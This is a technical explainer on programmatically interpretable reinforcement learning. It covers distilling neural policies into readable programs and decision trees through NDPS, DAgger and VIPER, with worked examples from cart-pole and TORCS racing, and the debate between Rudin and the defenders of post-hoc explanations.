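# Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning: training with a neural network, deploying a program

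## What does it mean to train with a neural network and deploy a program?

Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a neural network to control something, then replace the network with a program that people can read. The program may be a few lines of code, a decision tree or a formula. Only the program is deployed. The name comes from *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018). One motive is regulation. According to Verma (2019), in *Verifiable and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning through Program Synthesis*, researchers have used neural networks to discover adaptive drug therapies for some diseases, but regulators are unlikely to approve the therapies because the networks are black boxes, whose inner workings nobody can follow.

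### Reinforcement learning and the neural policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a thermostat or a game player, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step, it takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A standard exercise is the cart-pole, in which a cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent pushes the cart left or right at every step. Four numbers describe the state: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and velocity. In the version that Verma and colleagues used, each step earns a reward of 1, and the episode ends when the pole tips more than 15 degrees from vertical, the cart strays too far from the centre, or 200 steps have passed.

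A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. The return is the total reward that a policy collects, often with later rewards discounted, and it is the measure of performance. In symbols, the return of a policy π is

R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later rewards. Without discounting, the return on the cart-pole is simply the number of steps for which the pole stays up.

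A related quantity, the Q-function, gives the return expected after taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on. Comparing the Q-values of different actions in the same state shows how much the choice matters. If the pole is upright and still, a push either way might leave the expected return close to 200. If the pole is already falling to the right, one push might give an expected return of 190 and the other 10.

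Deep reinforcement learning stores the policy in a neural network, a stack of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights. Training nudges the weights in the direction that raises the return, which works well because a small change in the weights usually makes a small change in behaviour. The trained network is very hard to read. One network that Verma describes, trained to drive a simulated car, has three hidden layers of 600 units each. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, those three layers alone have 720,000 weights between them, and no single weight corresponds to anything like "the car is drifting left". An engineer can feed the network any state and see which action comes out, but this doesn't show what the network will do in states that nobody has tried.

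### From network to program

A policy language is a small programming language, defined by a grammar, for writing policies. For a thermostat, it might allow only comparisons between the temperature and a number, and commands to switch the heating on or off. A sketch narrows the language further by fixing the program's general shape and leaving parts to fill in, such as "if the temperature is below [blank], switch the heating on; otherwise switch it off". A policy written in such a language is called a programmatic policy.

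Verma and colleagues give a one-line program for the cart-pole. It adds up recent readings of the cart's position, subtracts the latest reading of the pole's velocity, and pushes the cart one way if the result is above zero and the other way if it is not. A reader can immediately see that the program doesn't use the cart's velocity or the pole's angle, which nobody could tell about a network by glancing at its weights.

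Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification or scores well on an objective. A synthesiser for the thermostat would try rules and thresholds until one kept the room near 20 degrees while using little fuel. The search is harder for more complex tasks, because the number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length and because a program's structure can't be adjusted slightly the way a network's weights can. Changing one comparison sign can make a good controller useless. Verma and colleagues report that the return varies irregularly between similar programs, so a search guided by return alone does poorly.

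A trained network gives the program a much easier target to fit, because it recommends an action for every state, while the environment provides only a score that accumulates over a whole episode. Distillation means fitting a simpler model to the outputs of a more complex one, and a network used this way is called a neural oracle. For example, one could record whether a neural thermostat heats at each of a thousand temperatures, then find the threshold that best reproduces those choices.

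Errors can compound in plain copying, though. One wrong push tilts the pole to an angle that the oracle never let it reach. The training data contain no examples from that angle, so the copy makes further errors. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse this can make the copy. Suppose the copy departs from the oracle in a fraction ε of the states the oracle visits, and the penalty for each step is at most 1. Over T steps, the copy's total penalty can then exceed the oracle's by up to T²ε. With 200 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 400, which is uninformative because the total penalty can't exceed 200.

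Their remedy is dataset aggregation, or DAgger. It runs the oracle, records its actions and fits a first copy to them. It then runs the copy, records the states the copy reaches, including bad ones, and looks up the oracle's action in each. It adds these pairs to the data and fits a new copy to all of it. After several rounds, it keeps the copy that does best on a validation test. On the cart-pole, DAgger lets a poor program tip the pole, looks up the push the network would have made at that angle, and adds the answer to the next program's training data.

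This improves the bound on the extra cost. Let ε now be the rate of disagreement in the states that the copy visits. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the oracle acts from then on. With u equal to 1, the figures above give an extra cost of at most 2. If a single mistake can't be corrected, u can be as large as T, and the improvement disappears.

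This second bound holds for any policy, however it was found. The proof that DAgger will find a policy with a small ε is less useful for programs, because Ross and colleagues assume a strongly convex loss, roughly a bowl-shaped one with a single lowest point, and a space of programs has no such shape. A synthesiser may also miss the best-fitting program.

Verma and colleagues first train a neural network by ordinary reinforcement learning, without regard for readability. They then use it as an oracle to find a program in the policy language. Finally, they discard the network and let the program act. The program need not match the network perfectly, since the network is a guide for the search and the finished program is judged by its return.

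The cart-pole task counts as solved at a score of 195 out of 200. Their network scored 197.53, while the programs found by two versions of their search scored 183.15 and 143.21, so only the network solved the task. A program can fall short because no program in the language is good enough or because the search missed one that is. The 40-point gap between the two versions suggests that missing better programs was at least part of the problem.

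### Replacing a black box or explaining it

A more common response to an opaque network is to deploy it anyway and build a second, simpler model to explain it. In the best-known case against doing this for high-stakes decisions, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original model and make it unnecessary. If the simpler model agrees with the network 90% of the time, its explanations are wrong the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which ones are wrong has no good reason to trust any of them.

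Agreement on outputs would not be enough either, since two models can reach the same answers from different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history both correlate with race, so COMPAS may have produced the same pattern without using race. Using a second model to explain the first also gives engineers two models to troubleshoot when something goes wrong. The abstract of Rudin's later talk, *Don’t debug your black box, replace it* (2019), adds that an explanation can leave people more confused than the black box alone would.

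Deploying a program changes the consequences of copying the network imperfectly. Suppose a program matches its oracle in 90% of states. If it were used to explain a network still in use, it would mislead readers about the other 10%. If the program is itself the controller, it describes the controller's behaviour exactly in every state, because the machine executes the same text that a person reads. Performance may still suffer if the oracle's action was better in the states where the two differ. Rudin's objection also applies again if someone treats the program as a guide to how the discarded network worked.

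Rudin's other main claim, that accuracy and interpretability need not trade off, applies less well to control. Rudin's evidence includes a three-rule model that uses age and past crimes to predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. But the claim is chiefly about prediction from structured data with meaningful features. In control, errors affect later states, and the 2018 programs performed worse than the network on the cart-pole, even with just four meaningful inputs. Rudin does accept using black boxes during discovery, for example to establish how good a result is attainable. Programmatic methods give black boxes a larger role, since the network's actions shape the final program.

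*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that explanations of a black box are valuable if they help users, without claiming that they reproduce its reasoning. It points out that human experts' explanations often fail to match the process behind their judgments too, yet people still rely on them. In one study it cites, radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions rose by 4.7 percentage points when the system highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. In another, explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change with its input. The paper acknowledges that the evidence is mixed, and that in at least one experiment explanations worsened the joint performance of people and machine.

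The reply is persuasive about usefulness but doesn't address the point about faithfulness. Its best evidence also comes from a setting in which a doctor looks at each output and can overrule it. Nobody reviews each action of a cart-pole controller before it moves the cart, so any inspection has to happen beforehand, and for that an exact text is more useful than a helpful approximation. The reply is strongest where no readable replacement exists. X-ray images may be such a case, and Verma and colleagues tested their method only on tasks with symbolic inputs such as speeds and positions, leaving perception for future work.

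Hatherley and colleagues also borrow a distinction between inference opacity and training opacity from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. Replacing the network with a short program removes inference opacity, the inability to say why a model gives a certain output for a certain input. Training opacity, the inability to say how the training data led to the model's parameters, remains because the program's constants still come from a search steered by a network that nobody understood.

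### Earlier work

Both halves of the idea predate 2018. In the 1990s several groups tried to extract rules from trained networks. The closest precursor is Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN uses the network as an oracle to grow a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in a classification. The network first labels its own training examples. The algorithm then expands the branch where agreement with the network could improve most, which it estimates by multiplying the share of cases that reach the branch by the share of those cases on which the tree and network disagree.

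An ordinary tree learner runs short of data in the lower branches. TREPAN can generate new examples that meet all the conditions leading to a branch and have the network label them, so it uses at least 1,000 examples to choose each question. Craven and Shavlik compared the resulting trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN tree's agreement with network |
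|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

In all four tasks, the tree extracted from the network was more accurate than the tree learned directly, although the difference was not statistically significant on the promoter data. Training a network first therefore improved the tree's accuracy as well as providing an explanation. Craven and Shavlik still presented their trees as descriptions of networks, and their tasks were single classifications, in which one answer does not affect the next question.

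The practice of replacing the original model came from a second line of work. In *Model compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) started with ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers, which performed best but took too much memory and time for devices such as hearing aids. They compressed these ensembles into smaller, faster models to replace them. They wanted to save storage and time, not to make the models readable. Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning produces a readable model, as in the first line of work, and uses it in place of the original, as in the second, but does so for policies that act over many steps.

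### Fidelity, return and readability

Fidelity is how often, or how closely, a program's actions match the oracle's. It differs from return, and a program can score high on one and low on the other. A program could agree with the oracle in 99% of states and still drop the pole every time, if the remaining 1% are the states in which the pole has begun to fall. The factor u in the DAgger bound accounts for this. Another program could keep the cart well to the left of where the oracle keeps it and still balance the pole for all 200 steps, earning the full return even though many of its pushes differ from the oracle's. Fidelity also depends on whether it is measured in the states the oracle visits or in those the program visits.

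Craven and Shavlik's promoter results show the same thing for classification. The tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of cases, yet the tree was only 3 points less accurate. A stretch of DNA either is or is not a promoter, so one of the two had to be right in every disagreement, and the tree was right in about 40% of them.

Readability is harder to define and measure than either. Rudin holds that it has no all-purpose definition and depends on the domain. Verma and colleagues call it qualitative and hard to demonstrate by experiment. They base their argument on the compactness of the programs and did not test any readers. Craven and Shavlik counted the questions in each tree and the symbols in those questions as a stand-in for comprehensibility. These two counts can conflict. On the heart-disease data, the TREPAN trees averaged fewer questions than the C4.5 trees (11.8 against 17.5) but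 more symbols (20.8 against 17.5), because each question was more complicated.

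## How does a neural network guide the search for a program?

In the 2018 paper that named the field, Verma and colleagues defined the problem as finding the best program of a given shape for a given environment. Their algorithm, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), uses a neural oracle to guide the search. They tested it mainly on a simulated racing car and published the resulting programs with their lap times.

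### The problem and the policy language

Formally, the environment is a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent sees only an observation, such as a car's sensor readings, rather than the full state. The next state depends only on the current state and action, with some randomness. A history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy maps each history to the next action, so it can respond to how a reading has changed as well as to its latest value.

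Given an environment and a sketch S, the task is to find

e* = arg max R(e), over all programs e that S permits

where R(e) is the return of program e. The definition doesn't mention a neural network, which is only a means of finding e*. It doesn't mention readability either. Verma and colleagues leave that to the language and the sketch, so whoever writes the sketch decides in advance what counts as readable.

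Programs in the policy language work on numbers and sequences of numbers. They can contain constants, variables and basic operators such as addition, comparison and if-then-else. Two other functions, peek and fold, process histories of sensor readings. If h is the history of one sensor, peek(h, −1) gives its latest reading and peek(h, −2) the one before. The function fold combines the elements of a sequence one after another, so fold(+, h) adds up the readings. Since histories grow as the car drives, fold covers only a fixed number of recent readings, five in the racing experiments.

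### A sketch made of PID controllers

The language permits far too many programs to search, so the racing experiments use a sketch built around a standard engineering device. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller keeps a measured quantity close to a target. It computes the error, which is the target minus the reading, and adds up three terms. The proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term responds to the sum of past errors, which corrects a small shortfall that persists. The derivative term responds to how fast the reading is changing and so limits overshooting. In the policy language, with a target ε, the terms are

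P = ε − peek(h, −1)

I = fold(+, ε − h)

D = peek(h, −2) − peek(h, −1)

and the controller's output is c₁P + c₂I + c₃D. The target doesn't appear in D because it cancels when one error is subtracted from the next.

The sketch permits a single PID controller, or an if-then-else that switches between several. Each condition compares a weighted sum of the latest sensor readings with zero, or joins several such comparisons with "and" or "or". The search determines which sensors to use, the values of the constants, the number of controllers and when to switch between them.

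### Why imitate, and how the search proceeds

Return alone is a poor guide for the search. *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013) describes the simulator's competition software, in which a controller acts about every 20 milliseconds. A 54-second lap therefore involves about 2,700 decisions, and the return is a single total for all of them.

The oracle makes it possible to score each decision separately. Let H be a set of recorded histories and N(h) the network's action after history h. The distance of a program e from the oracle is

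d(e) = Σ ‖e(h) − N(h)‖, summed over all h in H

If a program accelerates slightly too hard at one point, its distance increases slightly, and the rest of its score is unaffected. The computer can also evaluate d(e) on recorded data without racing the car again. Low distance doesn't guarantee high return, for the reasons given earlier about fidelity, so NDPS still uses return to choose its starting program and to decide when to stop.

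NDPS first runs the trained network for one lap and records the sensor readings and actions. It then generates a pool of programs that closely imitate this record, tests each on the track, and starts its search from the one with the highest return. Verma and colleagues found the final result quite sensitive to the choice of starting program.

Each round of the search then starts with a DAgger step: NDPS races the current program for a lap, looks up the network's action for each observation, and adds the observation-action pairs to H. These actions may be poor, however. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search*, a 2022 paper discussed below, points out that an imperfect oracle can also make mistakes in states it seldom visits.

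Next, NDPS looks for programs similar in structure to the current one. It replaces the constants with blanks, removes some of the expressions and generates replacements that follow the rules of the sketch, trying shorter ones first. It fills the blanks in the resulting templates by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the constants tried so far to build a statistical model of how the distance depends on them, then uses the model to pick the next ones. The template and constants with the smallest distance become the new program.

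Finally, NDPS races the new program. If the return has improved, another round begins. If not, the search stops and outputs the previous program, even if the new one imitates the oracle better and a few more changes would have made it faster.

Verma and colleagues also tried filling in the constants with a solver for logical and arithmetical constraints. Each recorded history gives a constraint that the program's output must match the oracle's to within a fixed error, and the solver looks for constants that satisfy as many constraints as possible, allowing for their weights. The higher of the two cart-pole scores reported earlier came from the solver and the lower from Bayesian optimisation. On MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the solver's program scored −108.06, just above the −110 that counts as success, while the program from Bayesian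 optimisation scored −143.86 and the network scored −84.73. The solver works well when there are only two or three possible actions, but it doesn't scale to continuous ones such as pressure on a pedal, so all the racing programs come from Bayesian optimisation.

### A learned driver, worked by hand

The Open Racing Car Simulator (TORCS) offers up to 89 sensors and five controls. Verma and colleagues used its practice mode, in which a single car drives without race strategy, with 29 sensors and two controls, the accelerator and the steering. As Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, write it out, the reward at each step is

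V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line. The car earns reward for speed along the track and loses some for moving sideways or straying from the centre.

The acceleration program that NDPS found for Aalborg, the harder of two training tracks, uses two of the 29 sensors. One gives the engine speed, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The other, TrackPos, is 0 on the centre line and 1 or −1 at the edges of the track. With P, I and D computed from the engine speed, the program amounts to this:

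```
if −0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001 then target = 0.44
else target = 0.40
acceleration = 3.97 × P + 0.01 × I + 48.79 × D
```

Suppose the engine speed has been steady at 0.42 for five readings. If the car is on the centre line, the target is 0.44 and the error is 0.02. The proportional term contributes 3.97 × 0.02 = 0.0794, and the integral term contributes 0.01 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.001. The derivative term is zero because the speed is steady. The output is about +0.080. If the car is anywhere else, the target is 0.40, the error is −0.02, and the same calculation gives about −0.080. The accelerator runs from 0 (no gas) to 1 (full gas), and the simulator clips values outside this range, so the first output applies a little gas and the second applies none.

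The derivative term has a large constant, so even small changes in engine speed matter. If the engine speed stayed at 0.418 for four readings and then rose to 0.420, the term would contribute 48.79 × (−0.002), or about −0.098. With the car on the centre line, the output would fall from +0.080 to about −0.017, and the pedal would come up before the engine reached its target speed.

The program should nearly always use the target of 0.40 and behave like a single controller, although it appears to have one mode for the middle of the track and another for the rest. On a track 10 metres wide, a TrackPos of 0.001 is 5 millimetres, and a moving car will seldom stay that close to the centre line. A reader who knows the grammar but not the scale of the sensor could easily misjudge what the program does.

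The steering program for Aalborg is a single PID controller with no conditions. It is applied to TrackPos, with a target of 0 and constants of 0.97, 0.05 and 49.98. If the car has stayed at 0.1, a little to the left of the centre, the output is 0.97 × (−0.1) + 0.05 × (−0.5), or about −0.12. Negative values steer right, so the wheels turn about 2.6 degrees back towards the centre.

Neither program uses the sensors that measure the distance to the edge of the track ahead. The steering responds to a bend only after the bend has begun to move the car off the centre line, and the accelerator doesn't respond to the bend directly. A reader can easily see this in the programs, and it suggests why they drive slowly on a winding track.

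The programs for the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, have the same structure but different constants. The target engine speeds are higher, at 0.64 and 0.60, and the constant on the integral term is 5.02 instead of 0.01. When the engine has been running steadily at 0.02 below its target, the program outputs about 0.52, compared with 0.08 for the Aalborg program. The CG-Speedway-1 program works almost like a switch, while the Aalborg program presses the pedal down gradually over a wide range of engine speeds.

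### Lap times on the training tracks

Verma and colleagues compared the full NDPS method with the network and with versions that each lacked one component. A timeout means that twelve hours of searching produced no program that could complete the race.

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 (easier) | Aalborg (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 54.27 s | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS program | 61.56 s | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS without conditionals | 61.60 s | 2:45.13 |
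| NDPS without an oracle | 2:07.09 | timeout |
| NDPS without added histories | timeout | timeout |
| NDPS without the sketch | timeout | timeout |

The program's laps took 13% longer than the network's on the easier track and 45% longer on Aalborg. Aalborg is 2,588 metres long, so the network averaged about 85 km/h there and the program about 59 km/h. According to Rajabpour and colleagues, the published results for the network and the program come from only three models, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

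The oracle clearly helps. Without it, the search found a program that took twice as long on the easier track and found nothing usable on Aalborg. But the oracle helps little if the search uses only the oracle's actions from its own lap. The version without added histories copied those actions and never completed a race, because its errors compounded as in the plain copying described earlier.

Conditionals contributed much less. Removing them added 0.04 seconds to the lap time on the easier track. This fits the published program for that track, where the band around the centre line is even narrower (0.0001, or half a millimetre on a 10-metre track). NDPS can nest up to five if statements, but when two programs lap within a second of each other it selects the one with fewer, because a different starting position alone can change the time by that much. That rule favours the version without conditionals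 on the easier track. On Aalborg, conditionals cut the lap time by about six seconds, but they rarely take effect in the published acceleration program, so some of that difference may come from the two searches settling on different constants.

### How much the sketch contributes

The sketch seems to matter at least as much as the oracle. On the easier track, the search with a sketch and no oracle produced a slow driver, while the search with an oracle and no sketch produced none. Verma and colleagues explain that a program drawn at random from the full language is extremely unlikely to be any good. Good programs may exist outside the sketch, but this search could not find one there in twelve hours, even with a network to copy.

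A sketch of PID controllers also contains a lot of knowledge about driving. Engineers have long used these controllers to hold a quantity steady, and keeping a car in the middle of a track is a similar task. A PID controller with constants set by hand can get round the track without any learning. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) used one as a baseline in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, where they retested NDPS with 25 random seeds per track. On Aalborg, the median lap took 244 seconds for the hand-set controller, 163 for the NDPS program and 101 for the network. Learning therefore cut the hand-set controller's lap time by a third, but the network was still much faster.

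The hand-set controller never crashed on any of the five tracks tested. The NDPS programs crashed in 40% of the runs on Aalborg and 92% of those on Alpine-2, a harder track. The networks crashed at the same rates as the programs on all five tracks, probably because a network that hasn't learned to complete a lap gives the search no good driving to imitate. If so, programs that imitate a network pick up its failures as well as its speed, even when they have a PID structure.

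It is less clear whether a person or the search chose the target engine speeds. The 2018 paper describes the target in the sketch as a known constant, which suggests that a person supplied it, but the 2019 paper lists it among the learned parameters. The difference matters for the acceleration program because the target largely determines the car's pace. If a person chose 0.40 for Aalborg and 0.60 for the easier track, that person, not the search, made one of the main decisions about how fast to drive.

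The restrictions may also have benefits. Verma and colleagues suggest that a well-designed sketch acts as a regulariser, keeping the search from fitting quirks of the training data. They credit it with smoother steering and better driving on unfamiliar tracks, although Rajabpour and colleagues dispute the latter.

### Searching without a fixed controller

*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) keeps the neural oracle and the added histories but drops the PID sketch. It uses a general-purpose functional language in which every expression has a type, such as a number or a true-or-false value. The search tries replacing each expression in the current program with every other expression of the right type, up to a fixed depth. The types rule out many useless candidates, such as programs that multiply a number by "true". The search can also reuse the expression it is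 replacing as a building block, so a program can grow over several rounds well beyond the depth limit. This takes much less work than searching to a greater depth. In one of the paper's experiments, a single search to depth five evaluated about as many programs as twenty rounds at depth four.

The main test was a pendulum that the controller must swing up and balance by applying a limited torque. A network with two hidden layers of 24 units served as the oracle. After four rounds the search found a program that could do the task:

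x₁ × cos(exp(sign(x₃ + exp(x₂)² − 1)))

This program is short, but few people would understand it at a glance. The sign function returns 1 or −1 (or, rarely, 0, when its input is exactly 0), so in practice the cosine takes only two values, about −0.91 and 0.93. The program therefore multiplies x₁ by one of two constants, depending on whether x₃ + exp(x₂)² − 1 is positive. The paper lists the inputs as the sine of the angle, the cosine and the velocity, but its own hand-written controller makes sense only if x₁ is the cosine and x₂ the sine. On that reading, the program is sensible. When the pendulum hangs down, the program pushes in the direction of the swing to build up speed, and near the top it pushes against the lean. This strategy isn't apparent from the nested functions, which the search chose because they fitted the oracle's actions.

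By the 56th round, the program had grown to 121 tokens (function calls and arguments). It matched the network's behaviour more closely than the short program did, but it performed only slightly better and was much harder to read. Continuing the search to get a closer match can therefore lose the readability that was the reason for replacing the network.

Human choices still shape the result, but now through the language's vocabulary instead of the program's structure. The language includes seven constants (−6, −1, 0.5, 0.6, 1, 8 and 10), exactly those in the hand-written controller that the paper used as the oracle in an earlier experiment. In that experiment, ten rounds of search didn't recover the original program even though every necessary piece was available, but they did find another that could swing up and balance the pendulum from any state. The program copied from the network uses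 only one of the constants, −1, so the choice of numbers probably helped less in that case. A pendulum also has just two state variables, compared with the racing car's 29 sensors, and the paper doesn't test whether the method could find a driving program without being given the form of a controller.

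## How is a neural policy turned into a decision tree?

A decision tree is a narrower policy language than the ones described so far, with no arithmetic and no memory of past readings. Each internal node compares one reading with a threshold to choose between two branches, and each leaf gives an action. These limits let standard software fit a tree to a table of examples without anyone designing a sketch. The best-known method for copying a neural policy into a tree is VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018).

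### Why trees are hard to train from reward

*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) shows a tree for a game in which a tiger chases an antelope around a five-by-five grid. The tree is three comparisons deep, so it has at most eight leaves to cover all 625 arrangements of the two animals. If the antelope is near the left wall and the tiger is far to the right, the tiger moves across to close the gap. In open ground, the tiger moves up if its own height is 0.4 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, and down otherwise. This rule doesn't use the antelope's height, although the paper describes it as moving up when the tiger is below its prey. Each node in an ordinary tree uses only one reading, so comparing the two heights would take several nodes, each with its own threshold. A policy that depends on how readings relate to each other can therefore need a large tree.

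As with other programs, reward is a poor guide to where the thresholds should go. Moving a threshold slightly often changes nothing, because the agent visits no states between the old and new values. When it does have an effect, a whole group of states may switch to another branch, changing the behaviour abruptly. There are also far too many trees to try one by one. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, estimate that a game on a grid of 16 squares has about 10 billion possible trees of depth three. A learner also cannot judge each branch separately, because changing the action in one state changes which states come up later. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, prove that finding the best tree of a given shape is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every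 case.

Bastani and colleagues trained trees from reward with fitted Q-iteration, an established method, but scored only 104.3 out of 200 on the cart-pole after 200,000 practice runs. Other researchers have trained "soft" trees, in which a state passes partly down both branches, and then hardened them into ordinary ones. Vos and Verwer (2024) report in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that hardening usually reduces performance significantly.

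### How VIPER works

VIPER uses the neural policy as an oracle to label states with actions, because fitting a decision tree to labelled examples is routine. It mostly follows DAgger, but it also uses the oracle's Q-function to measure how much each decision matters.

Each round starts with the usual DAgger step of running the current tree and adding the oracle's actions to the data. VIPER then gives each state s the weight

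w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a

where V(s) is the return that the oracle expects from that state onwards. The weight is thus the return that the oracle would lose by taking the worst possible action once and then carrying on as normal. VIPER draws a new sample from the data, choosing states in proportion to their weights, and fits a tree to the sample. After the last round, it keeps the tree that performs best in validation.

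In the earlier cart-pole example, when the pole is falling, one push has a Q-value of 190 and the other 10, so the state's weight is the difference, 180. When the pole is upright and still, the two values might be 200 and 199, which gives a weight of 1. The falling state is then 180 times as likely to be sampled, so errors on it count much more when the tree is trained. Bastani and colleagues call states critical when the wrong action forfeits all later reward.

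Some networks learn action probabilities directly and have no Q-function. For these networks, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability instead. If a network chooses between two actions with probabilities of 99% and 1%, the weight is about 4.6, and if the probabilities are 60% and 40%, it is about 0.4. This treats the network's confidence as a measure of how much the choice of action matters, though the two may differ. Bastani and colleagues used this method for two of the trees described below, one for the cart-pole and one for a simplified version of the video game Pong.

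### A policy that copies well and earns nothing

Bastani and colleagues use a small artificial game to show why counting disagreements is not enough. With a limit of 30 steps, the game has a corridor of 19 squares, numbered from −9 to 9, and the agent starts at 0. Square 9 pays 29.5. A treasure worth 30 lies directly below square −8. Square −9 is a dead end, and any move that a square doesn't allow ends the game with nothing more to collect. (The paper leaves the gap between the two prizes as a constant α between 0 and 1, here set to 0.5.)

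The oracle walks left to square −8, steps down and collects 30. Suppose the policy language contains only two policies, "always go left" and "always go right".

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| States visited before the game ends | 10 | 10 |
| States where it disagrees with the oracle | 1 | 9 |
| Fidelity | 90% | 10% |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |

The left-going policy copies the oracle until square −8, where it walks past the treasure into the dead end. The right-going policy does the opposite of the oracle in every square from 0 to 8 and still earns almost the full return. The left-going policy therefore has higher fidelity but a lower return.

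The Q-function can correct the ranking if each disagreement is weighted by the return it loses, V(s) − Q(s, π(s)), where π(s) is the action the policy takes. Going right from any of squares 0 to 7 loses nothing, since the oracle could still turn round and reach the treasure in time. Going right from square 8 loses 0.5, because it gives up the larger prize. Going left from square −8 loses 30. Bastani and colleagues prove that the sum of these losses over the states a policy visits always equals the policy's shortfall in return relative to the oracle. Here the sums are 0.5 and 30, which match the actual shortfalls.

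VIPER's own weights don't correct it, however, because they depend on the worst action available. In every square where the oracle has a real choice, some forbidden move ends the game with nothing, so all of these squares have the same weight of 30. The weighted disagreement is 30 for the left-going policy and 270 for the right-going one, so a learner that minimised it would still choose the policy that earns nothing. The problem doesn't arise when there are only two actions, as on the cart-pole, because the only alternative to the oracle's action is also the worst one. With more actions, VIPER can give large weights to states where the likely mistakes are harmless. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) instead changes the rule by which the tree learner chooses its comparisons, so that it accounts for how much better or worse each action is.

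### What the theorem guarantees

The theory behind VIPER concerns a more general algorithm, Q-DAgger, which can train any kind of policy. Let ε be the average weighted disagreement on the training states, for the policy in the language that fits them best. The theorem states that, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies produced will very probably lose no more return than

Tε + c

where T is the number of steps and c hardly grows with T. The DAgger bound given earlier uses the unweighted rate of disagreement instead, and multiplies it by u, the cost of the worst possible mistake, as well as by T.

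DAgger's bound treats every mistake as the worst possible one, while Q-DAgger's weights each mistake according to the state where it happens. Suppose a cart-pole policy disagrees with its oracle in 1% of 200 steps, and the worst mistake lowers the total reward by 200. Leaving out c, DAgger's bound is 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400, no better than the bound for plain copying. Q-DAgger's bound is 200 × 0.01 = 2 if the mistakes all occur in states with a weight of 1. If they all occur in states with a weight of 180, it is 360, close to DAgger's.

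The case for VIPER depends on how well its trees perform, because the theorem doesn't cover trees and requires an impractical number of rounds. The theorem's proof, like DAgger's, needs a convex loss. VIPER refits its tree with CART, a standard algorithm that builds the tree from the top down, choosing the comparison that best separates the actions at each node and never revising an earlier choice. Bastani and colleagues describe this as a heuristic. The number of rounds the theorem requires grows with the square of T and the square of the largest weight, so a 200-step task with weights up to 200 would need on the order of a billion rounds. Their main experiment used 80.

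### Tree sizes and scores

| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Simplified Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Cart-pole | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. In Atari Pong, the network plays from screen images, but the tree receives a short list of numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity. The tree therefore replaces only the network's decision-making, and something else has to extract the numbers from the screen.

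On Pong, plain DAgger needed a tree of 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, about ten times as many as VIPER. For a score of 20, DAgger needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER 127. Bastani and colleagues think the likely reason is that VIPER concentrates on critical states. VIPER still needed a tree about six times as large to gain the last point.

The cart-pole tree has only one comparison and two leaves. Such a small tree is enough for the task, which supports the suspicion that Verma and colleagues' search missed better cart-pole programs. However, Bastani and colleagues used a slightly different version of the task, which also required the cart to move to the right.

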